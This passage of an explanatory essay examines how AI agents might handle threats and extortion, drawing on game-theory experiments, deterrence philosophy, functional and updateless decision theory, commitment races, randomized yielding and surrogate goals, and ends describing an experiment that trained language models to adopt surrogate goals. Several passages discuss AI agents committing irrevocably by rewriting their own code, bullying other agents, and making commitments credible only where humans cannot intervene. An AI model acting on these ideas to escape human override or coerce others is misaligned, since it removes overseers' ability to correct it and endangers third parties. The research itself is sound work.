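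Retaliation can also fail against people. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds, and in some pairs one player would receive an extra €10 for finishing at least 10% ahead. Many players with this incentive used strategies close to extortion. Their partners often withheld cooperation in response, but the extortioners did not soften, and in the pairs where only one player could win the bonus, they became harsher. Without the bonus, they would have earned less than the generous players in pairs without the incentive. A firm that cares more about its lead over a rival than about its own profit may be just as hard to discipline.

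Bob can keep his strategy fixed and leave Alice to adapt. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes fixed strategies, called unbending, against which an extortioner earns less the more she demands, so her most profitable choice is an even split. Some generous strategies have this property, so Bob can be mild and still hard to extort. But this works only if Alice adapts, and if neither player does, they can be stuck with a bad result.

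### Should an agent carry out a threat that has failed?

The students who refused to cooperate may have hoped to change their opponent's behavior. Retaliation is harder to justify when it can no longer do that. Philosophers argued about this during the Cold War, when deterrence relied on a threat to kill millions of people after it was too late to save anyone.

Gregory Kavka, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), imagines a person who probably can't prevent a terrible and unjust attack unless she intends a terrible retaliation that would harm innocent people. The intention would very likely deter the attack, and the retaliation would do no more harm than the attack, or not much more. If the attack came anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

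Kavka argues that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out. He starts from the premise that when this much harm is at stake, the consequences decide whether an act is right. Intending to retaliate has its own consequences, separate from those of retaliating. If the intention deters an attack, the retaliation never takes place, so forming the intention is right. Retaliating after an attack would still be wrong, because it would kill innocent people and prevent nothing.

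A second paradox is that a rational and good person cannot form the intention to retaliate. She knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it, and nobody can sincerely intend to do what they are sure they will decide against. Kavka concludes that it may be right for her to try to corrupt herself and become someone who would retaliate.

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis and two co-authors reject the first step because they hold that intending to kill innocent people is wrong whatever the intention prevents. Another worry is that a character corrupted for the sake of deterrence may also do wrong where deterrence doesn't justify it. This applies directly to AI agents, because their builders choose their character beforehand. The builders can remain good people while making an agent that would do wrong if provoked, but they have to hope that the trait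 doesn't show up elsewhere. Macé and colleagues describe a parallel in humans, who often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence, possibly because a disposition that evolved to deter spread beyond its purpose.

David Gauthier's question, in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), is whether carrying out the threat can be rational. He thinks it can, even when it does the agent nothing but harm, and his argument goes roughly like this:

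1. It is rational to adopt a deterrent policy if the agent expects to do better with it than without it, after counting the chance that it fails and the cost of carrying it out.
2. Nobody has really adopted the policy unless they intend to carry it out if it fails.
3. The decision to adopt the policy already took the cost of carrying it out into account.
4. So when deterrence fails, that cost is not a new reason to back out, and it is rational to go ahead.

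Suppose that without his button Bob would suffer ten thefts of $1,000 over the years. If he always presses it after a theft, each theft costs him $2,000, so the policy saves him money if it cuts the number of thefts to fewer than five. If it cuts them to two, he loses $4,000 instead of $10,000. According to Gauthier, it is rational for Bob to press the button both times, although he pays $1,000 each time and gets nothing back.

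The usual objection is that a good policy can require irrational acts. Derek Parfit makes the point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story about a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he then does is irrational. On this view, Bob was right to become someone who presses the button, but pressing it is still a mistake.

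Parfit's argument seems stronger. By the time Bob has to decide, he knows that this thief was not deterred, and the earlier calculation can't change that. Gauthier later moved away from his own position, arguing in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that an agent should stick to a plan only if she can still expect to do better than if she had never adopted it. A failed threat usually doesn't meet this condition, but a standing policy might if it has already prevented eight thefts out of ten.

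Who is right matters less to the builders of an AI agent. If the policy saves money overall, they have a reason to build an agent that follows it, whether or not each act is rational. On Parfit's view, retaliation, like refusal, has to be built in beforehand, because an agent that reasons well in the moment may decide against it.

### Protection without hitting back

An agent that never retaliates can replace some of the protection it gives up. The simplest substitute is a defense that makes the attack fail, like a lock that keeps out the thief who spends $500 to take $1,000. This works for things that can be guarded, such as an account holding computing time. It works badly when the attacker needs no access, as when Arden files a worthless patent suit that freezes Boyle's sales.

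Courts can protect an agent without punishing anybody. If a court makes the thief return the money, Bob is back at the baseline and the thief has lost only the $500 already spent. Theft then becomes unprofitable once Bob can expect to recover his money more than half the time. A strict never-retaliate rule would forbid him to ask for punitive damages, but he doesn't need them if recovery is reliable. He does need to know who the thief is, and the court needs power over the thief, which often rules out anonymous hackers and foreign governments. Courts are also slow, and Arden's suit depends on that.

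An agent that can't turn to a court may still have allies. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential targets could pledge to support each other, and considers what would happen if Alice's button took $1,000 each from ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If the ten stick together, she can gain little from any one of them and risks being punished by all, but otherwise she can extort them one at a time. The pledge is hard to keep because each would prefer that the others punish her. It also depends on allies who retaliate, so it would fail if every agent followed a never-retaliate rule.

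That leaves ending the relationship, which works when the target can find another partner and the aggressor can't easily find another target. If an extortioner allows Bob 1.91 points a round, he would do better to leave for somebody who cooperates and gives him 3. If only the aggressor can leave, the option works against Bob. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in a group could replace a partner, and 13 of the 29 players with that power turned to extortion. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, while their partners got 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. A small supplier that depends on one big customer is in the same position as those partners.

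These substitutes are of little use to an agent facing a stronger, anonymous or foreign aggressor who wants something that can't be locked away. An agent that never retaliates in that situation loses whatever the aggressor chooses to take.

### Self-defense and who started it

The no-extortion rule seems to avoid that problem because thieves still have to fear retaliation. But to follow it, the agent has to know which threats are defensive, and that depends on the baseline.

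Suppose Arden and Boyle once built a customer database together, under a contract that doesn't say who owns it. Boyle starts selling copies. Arden's agent warns that it will lock Boyle out of the database unless the sales stop. Boyle's agent answers that it will end the data feed if Arden does so. If the database belongs to Arden, Arden is deterring theft and Boyle is threatening harm so that it can keep stealing. If Boyle has a right to sell copies, Arden is the extortionist and Boyle is defending itself. Both agents could sincerely follow the same rule against extortion and still carry out their threats, because each takes its own view of their rights as the baseline.

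The other hard case comes from Robert Nozick's *Coercion* (1969). A slave owner beats a slave every day, and one day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is what would otherwise have happened, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to treat the slave. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes it a threat.

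For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a program that profitably steals from Boyle every night and then proposes to stop for a fee. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively defines the default as what an agent would have done if it were just maximizing its own utility. By that definition the program is making an offer, so a no-extortion rule would let it charge Boyle for stopping. Nozick's suggestion avoids this result, but it doesn't resolve the database dispute, where each side prefers the baseline that makes the other the aggressor.

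Builders could instead tie the baseline to the law, so that only violating somebody's legal rights counts as aggression. That would count the nightly thief as an aggressor. The two database agents would also have to ask a court before acting, which is probably the best they can do. But this baseline fails where no shared law applies, as between states, and Arden's worthless suit would be legal in many places. Baumann also mentions that an agent preparing strong counterthreats may look just like one preparing to extort. Its rivals may arm themselves in response, even if every agent follows the rule.

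An agent that is allowed to retaliate will sometimes do so by mistake. Suppose that Boyle's servers fail 100 times in a year and that Arden caused 10 of the failures. Boyle's agent identifies 9 of those 10, but it also blames Arden for 9 of the 90 accidents, so half of its 18 retaliations are undeserved. Each retaliation costs Boyle $1 million and Arden $2 million, so the 9 mistakes cost the two firms $27 million in total. That assumes Arden doesn't retaliate in turn, although its agent would have good reason to see each mistaken retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

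Tit for tat has this weakness too. Shulman notes that a single accidental defection can set off a cycle of defections. Two tit for tat players then take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and a second accident can leave them defecting permanently for 1 point each. The usual remedy is to forgive some defections at random. Shulman gives a forgiveness rate of one in ten for a strategy called generous tit for tat. If both players forgive at that rate, an accident leads to nine retaliations on average before one of them forgives.

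More forgiveness ends feuds sooner, but it also invites abuse. Each time Alice defects against a cooperating Bob, she gains 2 extra points, and if he retaliates, she loses 3 in the next round. If he forgives more than a third of the time, she profits by defecting. So if Bob can't tell accidents from attacks, he has to retaliate at least two times out of three, even if he wants to be as gentle as possible.

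## What does never yielding cost when the threatener does not back down?

Bob loses nothing by never yielding as long as everyone who might threaten him knows about his rule and minds losing money. But if somebody threatens him anyway, the rule makes him risk a large loss instead of accepting a small one.

Gauthier argued that it can be rational to retaliate even after deterrence has failed. Some decision theorists similarly think that Bob should refuse even after he has been threatened, and that he can work this out for himself without a rule.

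### Refusing with the letter in hand

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the claim with a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish the information, at a cost of $1 million to each of them. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the target can stop it. She starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always right. The target receives a letter from the program and must decide whether to pay.

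Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act that will cause the best result. The program is already running, so the agent will lose $1,000 if it pays and $1 million if it refuses, and it pays. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had taken, and it pays too. The blackmailer can predict that both agents will pay, so she blackmails them.

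Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory as a replacement. It starts from the observation that the blackmailer has, in effect, already run through the target's reasoning. Two working calculators give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048 because they are doing the same sum, although neither affects the other. Her prediction matches his decision for the same reason. So he should compare what happens if this reasoning ends in "pay" with what happens if it ends in "refuse". If it ends in "pay", she foresees that, starts the program and collects $1,000. If it ends in "refuse", she foresees that too and never starts the program, so refusing is better.

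Updateless decision theory reaches the same conclusion by slightly different reasoning. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks Bob for $100. If it lands tails, she gives him $1,000, but only if she predicts that he would have paid after heads. Once Bob has seen heads, paying only loses him $100. Before the toss, however, a plan to pay is worth $450 on average, so an updateless Bob pays. Getting a blackmail letter is like seeing heads. Refusing leaves Bob worse off once he has the letter, but he gets fewer letters if he is the kind of person who refuses. Under both theories, the agent chooses the policy that it would want others to have predicted.

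Neither theory supports a rule without exceptions. Suppose the blackmailer sometimes mistakenly sends the letter to a target who will refuse. If this happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs the target $900 on average, less than the $1,000 he would lose by being someone who pays. If it happens more than 0.1% of the time, refusing costs more, and an agent following functional decision theory pays.

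The theory is controversial. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal that rejected it, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that refusing while holding the letter seems odd, as if the target could control a prediction that somebody made yesterday. They answer that causal decision theorists do something just as odd. If the world is deterministic, an agent can take only one action, yet a causal decision theorist compares it with others that could not have happened. So a theory can't be rejected just for imagining impossible alternatives, but that leaves open which ones a target should imagine.

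### A reputation for refusing is enough

Henry Kissinger describes how Mao Zedong claimed that nuclear threats did not affect him and that China could accept hundreds of millions of deaths. Some readers have taken this as an example of functional decision theory. Jesse Clifton disagrees, because ordinary causal game theory already explains it. Mao said convincingly that he would not give in, and other governments thought he probably meant it, so they expected to gain nothing by threatening him. They did not need to model how he reasoned. Builders of AI agents do not need to settle this disagreement.

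DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an agent that follows causal decision theory can also bind itself to refuse before any threat arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such an agent would pay for the chance to do so. The theories therefore differ mainly in what they recommend to agents that haven't bound themselves by the time a threat arrives. The builders of an AI agent choose its rule beforehand, so the ordinary argument for binding oneself in advance gives them enough reason to consider a never-yield rule. But that argument also depends on the threatener learning of the rule, believing it, and taking it into account before committing to a threat.

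### What if the threatener reasons the same way?

Bob wants to be an agent that refuses threats whatever happens, because threateners who predict this will leave him alone. By the same reasoning, Alice wants to be an agent that carries out her threats whatever happens, because targets who predict this will give in.

The standard model for this is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives it the following payoffs. Alice's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

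| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Alice goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Alice knows Bob will swerve, she goes straight and gets 4 instead of 3. If she knows he will go straight, she swerves and gets 2 instead of 1. Bob is in the same position. A driver can't stay out of the game, since refusing to play amounts to swerving.

Suppose Bob throws his steering wheel out of the window where Alice can see it. She swerves, and he gets 4. Now suppose both think of this the night before the race, and each welds the steering in place without telling the other. They crash, and both get 1. Each may have reasoned well, because with these payoffs going straight is better for a driver who thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will swerve. If Alice and Bob both put that chance at 60%, they both weld the steering and crash.

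DiGiovanni argues that two updateless agents are in roughly this position. Each refuses to let its choice depend on what the other has demanded, because that would give the other power over it. So each has to guess what the other will do, and their guesses may not be compatible. A worse crash makes them more careful. If crashing were worth −97 instead of 1, going straight would make sense only for a driver at least 99% sure that the other would swerve. DiGiovanni therefore expects very aggressive demands to be uncommon, but he thinks some AIs might have values or beliefs unusual enough that they would make such demands anyway.

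A threat differs from Chicken in that the target usually loses more than the threatener when neither backs down. If Alice and Bob both commit to not backing down, Bob loses twenty times as much as Alice does.

A commenter on researcher Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes how thinking harder can fail to help two drivers heading toward each other. If Bob would swerve for a driver who always goes straight, Alice will become that driver, so Bob shouldn't swerve for one. But that makes Bob the same kind of driver, and two such drivers crash when they meet.

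### Racing to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, calls this the commitment races problem. It arises for agents that decide only by expected consequences, regardless of how their present situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to hit back. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless protecting their reputation matters more. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

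An agent loses the race to commit first if it learns about the other's commitment while it can still adapt to it, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. So it has a reason to commit before it has learned much about anybody, although it would make better commitments if it waited.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each modify themselves early on to punish bullies heavily. They use slightly different formulas for a fair split, so they disagree about what counts as bullying, and years later they meet and go to war. The formulas he mentions can give quite different splits. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 hours of computing time to divide, every hour is worth the same to either of them, and Alice can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the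 most it could get, so Alice gets 33 hours and Bob gets 67. If Alice has committed to the Nash solution and Bob to the other, they demand 117 hours between them, and Bob sees her demand for 50 as bullying.

People rarely get into fights like this, and Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might do worse. An AI could commit itself by changing its own code, whereas a person who swears revenge can calm down. Other AIs might find its commitments easier to believe, and some AI bullies may be hard to retaliate against.

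Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that commitment races only happen between agents who respond foolishly to somebody who seems committed. He says a sensible agent would refuse unfair demands often enough that making them earns no more than a fair demand would, so its opponents would have no reason to race to commit first. He also says an updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted.

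Soto accepts that updateless agents can learn, but he worries about which facts they should let change their actions. An agent that responds to more of what it learns can avoid more crashes, but others can exploit it more easily. It has to use its starting beliefs to choose how much to respond, and agents with different starting beliefs may choose policies that clash. Greater intelligence might not help, because the other side becomes more intelligent too, just as getting better at Go doesn't make it easier for an AI to beat a copy of itself.

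DiGiovanni replies that a policy of demanding a fair share and punishing unfair demands solves the whole problem only if nearly every capable agent adopts it, or if the other side adjusts to it. He sees no strong reason to expect either. Bob has refused to adjust his policy to Alice's, so he can't be confident that she will adjust hers to his. Alice could commit herself to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from her own, which would give Bob an incentive to adopt hers.

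Two premises remain in dispute. The first is that the threatener will treat the target's policy as fixed and choose the best reply to it. The second is that capable AIs will come to reason about bargaining in the same way. Yudkowsky finds the second plausible because he expects very intelligent agents to find a method that doesn't reward bullying. DiGiovanni replies that AIs may face high-stakes bargaining well before they are that capable, and that two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or notice different evidence.

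It's also unclear whether anything gives targets an advantage over threateners. Targets can band together, and more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but the threatener usually has less to lose. Both Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni think that advanced AIs will probably avoid the worst conflicts, so the argument is partly about how much confidence is reasonable. The reply to Yudkowsky seems right that refusing is a good policy against agents who respond to it, and that his argument doesn't show that nearly all agents will.

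### Who threatens an agent that won't pay?

The rule doesn't deter a threatener that committed itself before learning about the rule. Suppose a program threatens every firm on a list, including Bob's, and always follows through. Once the program exists, Bob can't deter it by refusing. But if someone built it because firms like Bob's tend to pay, a general habit of refusing might have stopped them. Under functional decision theory, Bob should refuse if the program's existence depended on how he and similar targets respond, and otherwise pay, but he will rarely know whether it did.

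Threateners can also misjudge the target. Many firms want people to think they never pay, so Arden's agent may dismiss Boyle's announcement as a bluff. It may also have tested an older version of Boyle's agent that did pay. Boyle's refusal can correct the mistake for next time, but only after Boyle has suffered the harm.

Some threateners want to cause harm for its own sake. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes a game of Chicken in which one type of opponent goes straight no matter what. Such an opponent need not be irrational, because it might prefer a crash to swerving. If a threatener would harm Bob for pleasure and offers to refrain for a price, paying may be the only way to prevent the harm, provided that the threatener keeps its word.

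That essay also considers an agent that committed itself before it had thought of such opponents. It suggests that the agent should work out what it would have committed to if it had known from the start that they were possible, and do that instead. This makes a never-yield agent less rigid, but it gives ordinary threateners a reason to pose as unusual ones.

Finally, a threatener may want to make an example of the target, as Arden might if it planned to send the same letter to a dozen other firms. If suing Boyle made each of them five percentage points more likely to pay the $1 million, the suit would earn Arden $600,000 on average, more than it costs. Boyle's reputation for refusing would not protect it, because Arden gains whether Boyle pays or is sued. Boyle would be safer if the other firms also had a reputation for refusing, because suing Boyle would then do nothing to make them pay.

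### Mortgages, taxes and boulders

A never-yield agent can also lose by refusing demands that aren't threats. "Pay your mortgage or lose the house" sounds like a threat, but Parfit would call it a warning, because the bank doesn't lose by repossessing the house. It gets its money back by selling it. An agent that refuses to pay loses the house without deterring banks from demanding payment.

A boulder rolling towards a car is an even clearer case. The driver swerves, and nobody thinks that this will encourage more boulders.

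People who defend ignoring threats tell these cases apart by asking whether the other side would do the harmful thing for its own reasons, even with no hope of influencing anyone by it. If it would, as with the bank, the agent should treat the demand like the boulder and take the option that leaves it better off. If it would not, as with Arden's worthless lawsuit, the agent should refuse.

The test is reasonable in principle, but it depends on motives that the target can't see. Suppose repossessing a run-down house costs the bank $30,000 and the house sells for $20,000. The bank might still repossess it, at a loss of $10,000, so that its other borrowers keep paying. That makes the bank's letter a threat, but the borrower would receive the same letter if repossession were profitable.

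A threatener can also arrange to pass the test. Arden could transfer its patent to a separate company and promise that company a bonus for every suit it files. The company would then sue Boyle to earn the bonus, whatever Boyle's agent was going to do. Defenders of never yielding answer that Boyle should still refuse if Arden set up the company to make Boyle give in. That seems right, but Boyle's agent would have to find out why the company exists and whether Arden would have set it up if it had expected firms to refuse.

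Taxes are an even harder case, because prison is expensive and a government would have little reason to jail tax evaders if doing so had no effect on whether anyone paid. By this test, a tax demand is a threat, and a never-yield agent managing a firm's accounts would refuse to pay. One reply is that the demand isn't unfair because most people want everyone to pay taxes, but this replaces a test of motive with a test of fairness, and agents with different formulas for a fair split disagree about what is fair.

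Builders will probably just tell the agent to obey the law, but they would then have to decide how that exemption treats lawful extortion. If it covers anything the other side has a legal right to do, it covers Arden's lawsuit wherever worthless suits are legal, and Boyle's agent can pay. If it covers only demands from public authorities, the agent may refuse to pay the mortgage.

### How much can the rule lose?

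Bob can tolerate about one undeterred threatener in ten because he stands to lose only ten times what Alice demands, but other harms can be much larger. If the demand is still $1,000 but refusing risks $1 million, refusing is better only if the chance of suffering the harm is below 1 in 1,000. If the harm is $1 billion, the chance has to be below one in a million. Even if paying would attract a hundred such demands, it would have to be below 1 in 10,000, and few builders could be that sure about threateners they have never met.

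A story of Parfit's shows how never yielding to threats can both help and harm someone. Two people share a desert island, and one has a bomb that could destroy it. He always carries out his threats, and he uses the bomb to enslave the other man. The slave then changes himself into someone who ignores all threats, and lets his master see the change. Threatening him is now pointless, so he is free. One day, the master forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless the other man gives him a coconut. The other man ignores the threat, and they both die. Parfit thinks the man was rational to change himself but not to die over a coconut, and he judges the case of the robber and the drug the same way.

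A human supervisor could prevent this kind of disaster by overruling the agent. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision over completely to a machine. The machine might then act on a mistake, such as a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system. An agent committed to refusing can make a similar mistake if it takes a real danger for a bluff. If the builders keep the power to overrule the agent, a threatener can pressure them instead.

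Never yielding may also harm people who didn't choose the rule. If hospitals ran their supply rooms on Boyle's software, Arden could threaten to disrupt the hospitals. If Boyle refused to yield and Arden carried out the threat, patients would bear much of the harm.

Yielding can be catastrophic too. A threatener whose threat is frightening enough can demand control of the target's systems instead of $1,000, and then get what it wants without further threats. An agent that always yields to avoid a larger loss could therefore lose nearly everything, through a single demand or a series of them.

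Never yielding, without exception, may well be justified for harms that the agent's owner could recover from, if undeterred threateners are rare. The rule is much harder to defend for harms that nobody could recover from, and even functional decision theory doesn't recommend it there unless the chance of suffering the harm is tiny. But making an exception for the worst cases can encourage threats that qualify for it. If Boyle's builders let the agent pay whenever refusing would cost more than $50 million, and Arden finds out, Arden will look for a way to threaten a loss of $51 million.

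## Can an agent yield sometimes, or limit the harm, without inviting threats?

If an agent makes an exception for losses above $50 million, Arden knows how large a loss to threaten. The agent can avoid this by yielding at random, with the odds set so that people who threaten it lose money on average. It still avoids some of the harm when somebody threatens it anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out such odds for the ultimatum game, and Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risk, extended them to threats.

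### Accepting a bad offer just rarely enough

Suppose the sum in the ultimatum game is $12 and an even split would be fair. A responder who rejects every offer below $6 is hard to exploit, but gets nothing whenever the proposer offers less.

Yudkowsky's responder sometimes accepts low offers when splitting $12. If the proposer keeps $7 and offers $5, the responder accepts slightly less than 6/7 of the time, so the proposer makes slightly less on average than the $6 an even split would have earned. If the proposer keeps $8, the responder accepts slightly less than 6/8 of the time. The proposer's average falls a little further below $6 as the offers get worse, so a greedier proposer always earns less than a more moderate one.

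| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | 86% of the time | Just under $6 | About $4.30 |
| $8 | 75% | Just under $6 | About $3.00 |
| $9 | 67% | Just under $6 | About $2.00 |
| $11 | 55% | Just under $6 | About $0.55 |

Rejecting more often would also deter low offers, but it would waste more money. Yudkowsky keeps rejections to a minimum because a 7:5 offer may be an honest mistake about what is fair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) describes an earlier version of his idea that didn't use randomness. An agent would accept a deal it considered unfair only if the other side also got less than it would from a fair deal. For example, the responder could take $4 if the proposer got $5.50 and the remaining $2.50 was wasted.

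The same reasoning gives a general rule. Write F for what the other side gets by treating the agent fairly, Y for what it gets if it makes a demand and the agent yields, and N for what it gets if the agent refuses. If the agent yields with probability p, the demand doesn't pay when

p < (F − N) / (Y − N)

In the 7:5 case, F is 6, Y is 7 and N is 0, which gives 6/7. For a threat, F is what the threatener would have had at the baseline.

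Samin applies the rule to a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. The fair arrangement is a coin toss, which gives each driver 2 on average. If Alice commits to going straight, Bob should swerve slightly less than 97% of the time. Alice can still commit to ignoring Bob's odds as firmly as he commits to using them, but Bob then loses about 3.8 on average, whereas a driver who never swerved would lose 100.

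### What random yielding saves Bob

The rule is Yudkowsky's and the $10,000 payoffs are Baumann's, but the calculations that combine them here are neither's.

If Bob doesn't retaliate, threatening him is profitable only if he pays more than a third of the time, so he can pay slightly less often than that without inviting threats. If Alice threatens him anyway, he loses $1,000 about a third of the time and $10,000 otherwise, which averages about $7,000, compared with the $10,000 he would lose by never yielding.

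A counterthreat helps much more. If Bob is certain to retaliate, he can pay slightly less than 5/7 of the time without attracting other extortionists. His average loss to an undeterred Alice is then about $3,900, including the cost of pressing his own button. Retaliating saves a Bob who yields at random about $3,100 against her because it lets him pay more often, whereas it costs a Bob who never yields an extra $1,000.

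Never yielding was better than always paying only if fewer than 1 in 10 threateners were undeterred and the rest were calculating extortionists. Yielding at random raised that limit to 1 in 7, or to about 1 in 4 if Bob retaliated.

How often Bob can yield without making threats profitable depends on the size of the demand and on what carrying out the threat costs Alice, not on what it would do to him. He can grant a demand for $100 five times in six. But if her button destroyed $1 million of his money and still cost her only $500, he could grant a demand for $1,000 no more than a third of the time, and he would lose about $667,000 on average. Samin's driver can swerve so often because a crash is as bad for Alice as for Bob. Random yielding therefore works well against threats that would ruin both sides, but badly against a threat that would ruin only the target and cost the threatener little.

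### How threateners can beat the odds

Bluffing is the simplest way. The calculation above assumes that Alice presses her button when Bob refuses. If she drops the matter instead, the threat has cost her nothing, so any chance of payment makes it worthwhile. Unlike a Bob who never yields, a Bob who sometimes yields has to allow for bluffs. If he thinks there is a one in ten chance that she will press the button, he expects a refusal to cost her only $50 on average, so he can pay no more than one time in 21 without making the threat profitable.

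Bob also has to know what pressing the button costs Alice. If he thinks it costs $500 and it really costs $200, paying a third of the time gives her an average profit of $200 per threat. Samin advises refusing outright if nothing is known about the threatener's payoffs, and otherwise yielding rarely enough to be sure that threats are unprofitable. If Bob knows only that the button costs Alice at least $200, he can pay just under a sixth of the time, and his average loss if she threatens him anyway rises to $8,500.

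Repeated offers are harder to deal with. Suppose the proposer in the $12 game first asks to keep $11, then asks for a dollar less after each rejection until the split is even. If the responder randomizes separately for each offer, the proposer averages about $10.30.

The responder could decide to accept only a fair offer after its first rejection. Suppose they are splitting $10 and the proposer opens with 9:1. The responder accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time, and otherwise the proposer falls back to 5:5. The proposer averages about $7.20 and the responder about $2.80, much less than the $5 the responder would get from an even split.

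Refusing all further offers would prevent this but lose good deals. A supplier might look for other customers, find none and come back with a better price. Samin suggests haggling first and randomizing only once, on the other side's final offer. But the responder has to recognize a final offer, and the proposer has a strong incentive to pretend that an earlier offer is final.

Deals can also fail because agents honestly disagree about what is fair. When Alice claimed 50 hours of computing time and Bob's formula gave her only 33, fixed commitments would have led to a fight. If Bob yields at random, he accepts her claim just under two-thirds of the time, which is better, but they still lose about a third of their deals. Bob could revise his idea of fairness when deals keep failing, but that would encourage Alice to insist on hers. If he never revises it, and the deals involve many terms rather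 than one number, he may refuse almost as often as an agent that never yields.

Finally, Bob may have to show that he really rolled the dice, since an agent that always pays could claim that each payment was the result of a roll. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) mentions cryptographic coin flipping and public randomness as ways to make a random choice checkable afterwards. In a typical cryptographic coin flip, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a sealed version. Both then open the seals and add the numbers, and the outcome depends on whether the total is odd or even, so neither side can rig it alone. If Alice won't take part, Bob can announce that he will use the next draw of a public lottery. This might be acceptable for a software firm, but a hospital would have to tell its patients that a lottery had decided whether to pay.

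### Giving the agent something harmless to protect

Even with perfect dice, Bob loses $10,000 whenever he refuses and Alice carries out her threat. Another approach keeps the agent just as willing to pay but makes its refusals harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann published the first blog post about it in 2017.

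Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines someone who fears death threats and changes her own values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive. The sphere is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent takes on so that threats will target it. For Bob, it could work like this:

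1. By default, Alice threatens to press her button. Bob's agent pays half the time.
2. Bob gives the agent a surrogate goal. It must now respond to a threat by Alice to burn $490 of her own money exactly as it would to a threat to press the button.
3. Alice learns about the goal. Threatening to burn money is just as likely to get her paid and costs $10 less if it fails, so she makes that threat instead.
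4. Half the time, the agent pays her $1,000. Otherwise it refuses, Alice burns her $490, and Bob loses nothing.

Bob's average loss per threat falls from $5,500 to $500. Alice's average gain rises from $250 to $255, so she has at least as much reason to threaten him as before. A surrogate goal reduces the damage from executed threats but doesn't reduce the number of threats. Bob still loses money whenever his agent pays, and Baumann warns that a malicious extortionist could use that money to become more powerful.

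A surrogate goal can be combined with other defenses. If the agent also yields at random, slightly less than a third of the time, an undeterred Alice who threatens to burn money costs Bob about $330 on average instead of $7,000. This works only if Alice wants the money. Someone who enjoys hurting Bob, or wants to frighten other targets, will still press the button. The goal also doesn't help against a thief, who makes no threat that it could redirect.

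The agent also has to keep paying to prevent something that doesn't hurt its owner. Once Bob knows that refusing is harmless, he will be tempted to have the agent refuse every time, but then Alice will go back to threatening to press the button.

In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk raises a related worry that developers who expect to be safe from the worst conflicts may build agents that demand more, and that others may then refuse to cooperate with the arrangement. One way around this is to install the surrogate goal first and let the agent decide afterwards how hard to bargain, because an agent that really dislikes money being burned has a reason not to demand too much.

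### Teaching language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a goal of this kind. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or it will pay to spread damaging rumors about his business. In a second version, ScamCo threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. In a third, it makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. A model with the right surrogate goal would give in to the burning threat as often as it gave in to the rumor threat before it had that goal, and would ignore the pointless threat.

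Some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to severe, believable threats and ignore harmless ones. They then compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
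- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on examples of the desired responses, using 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asks whether the message contains a threat to burn money. If so, a second prompt translates it into the ordinary threat, and a third asks the model to respond to the translation. The model that decides never sees that the threat was harmless.
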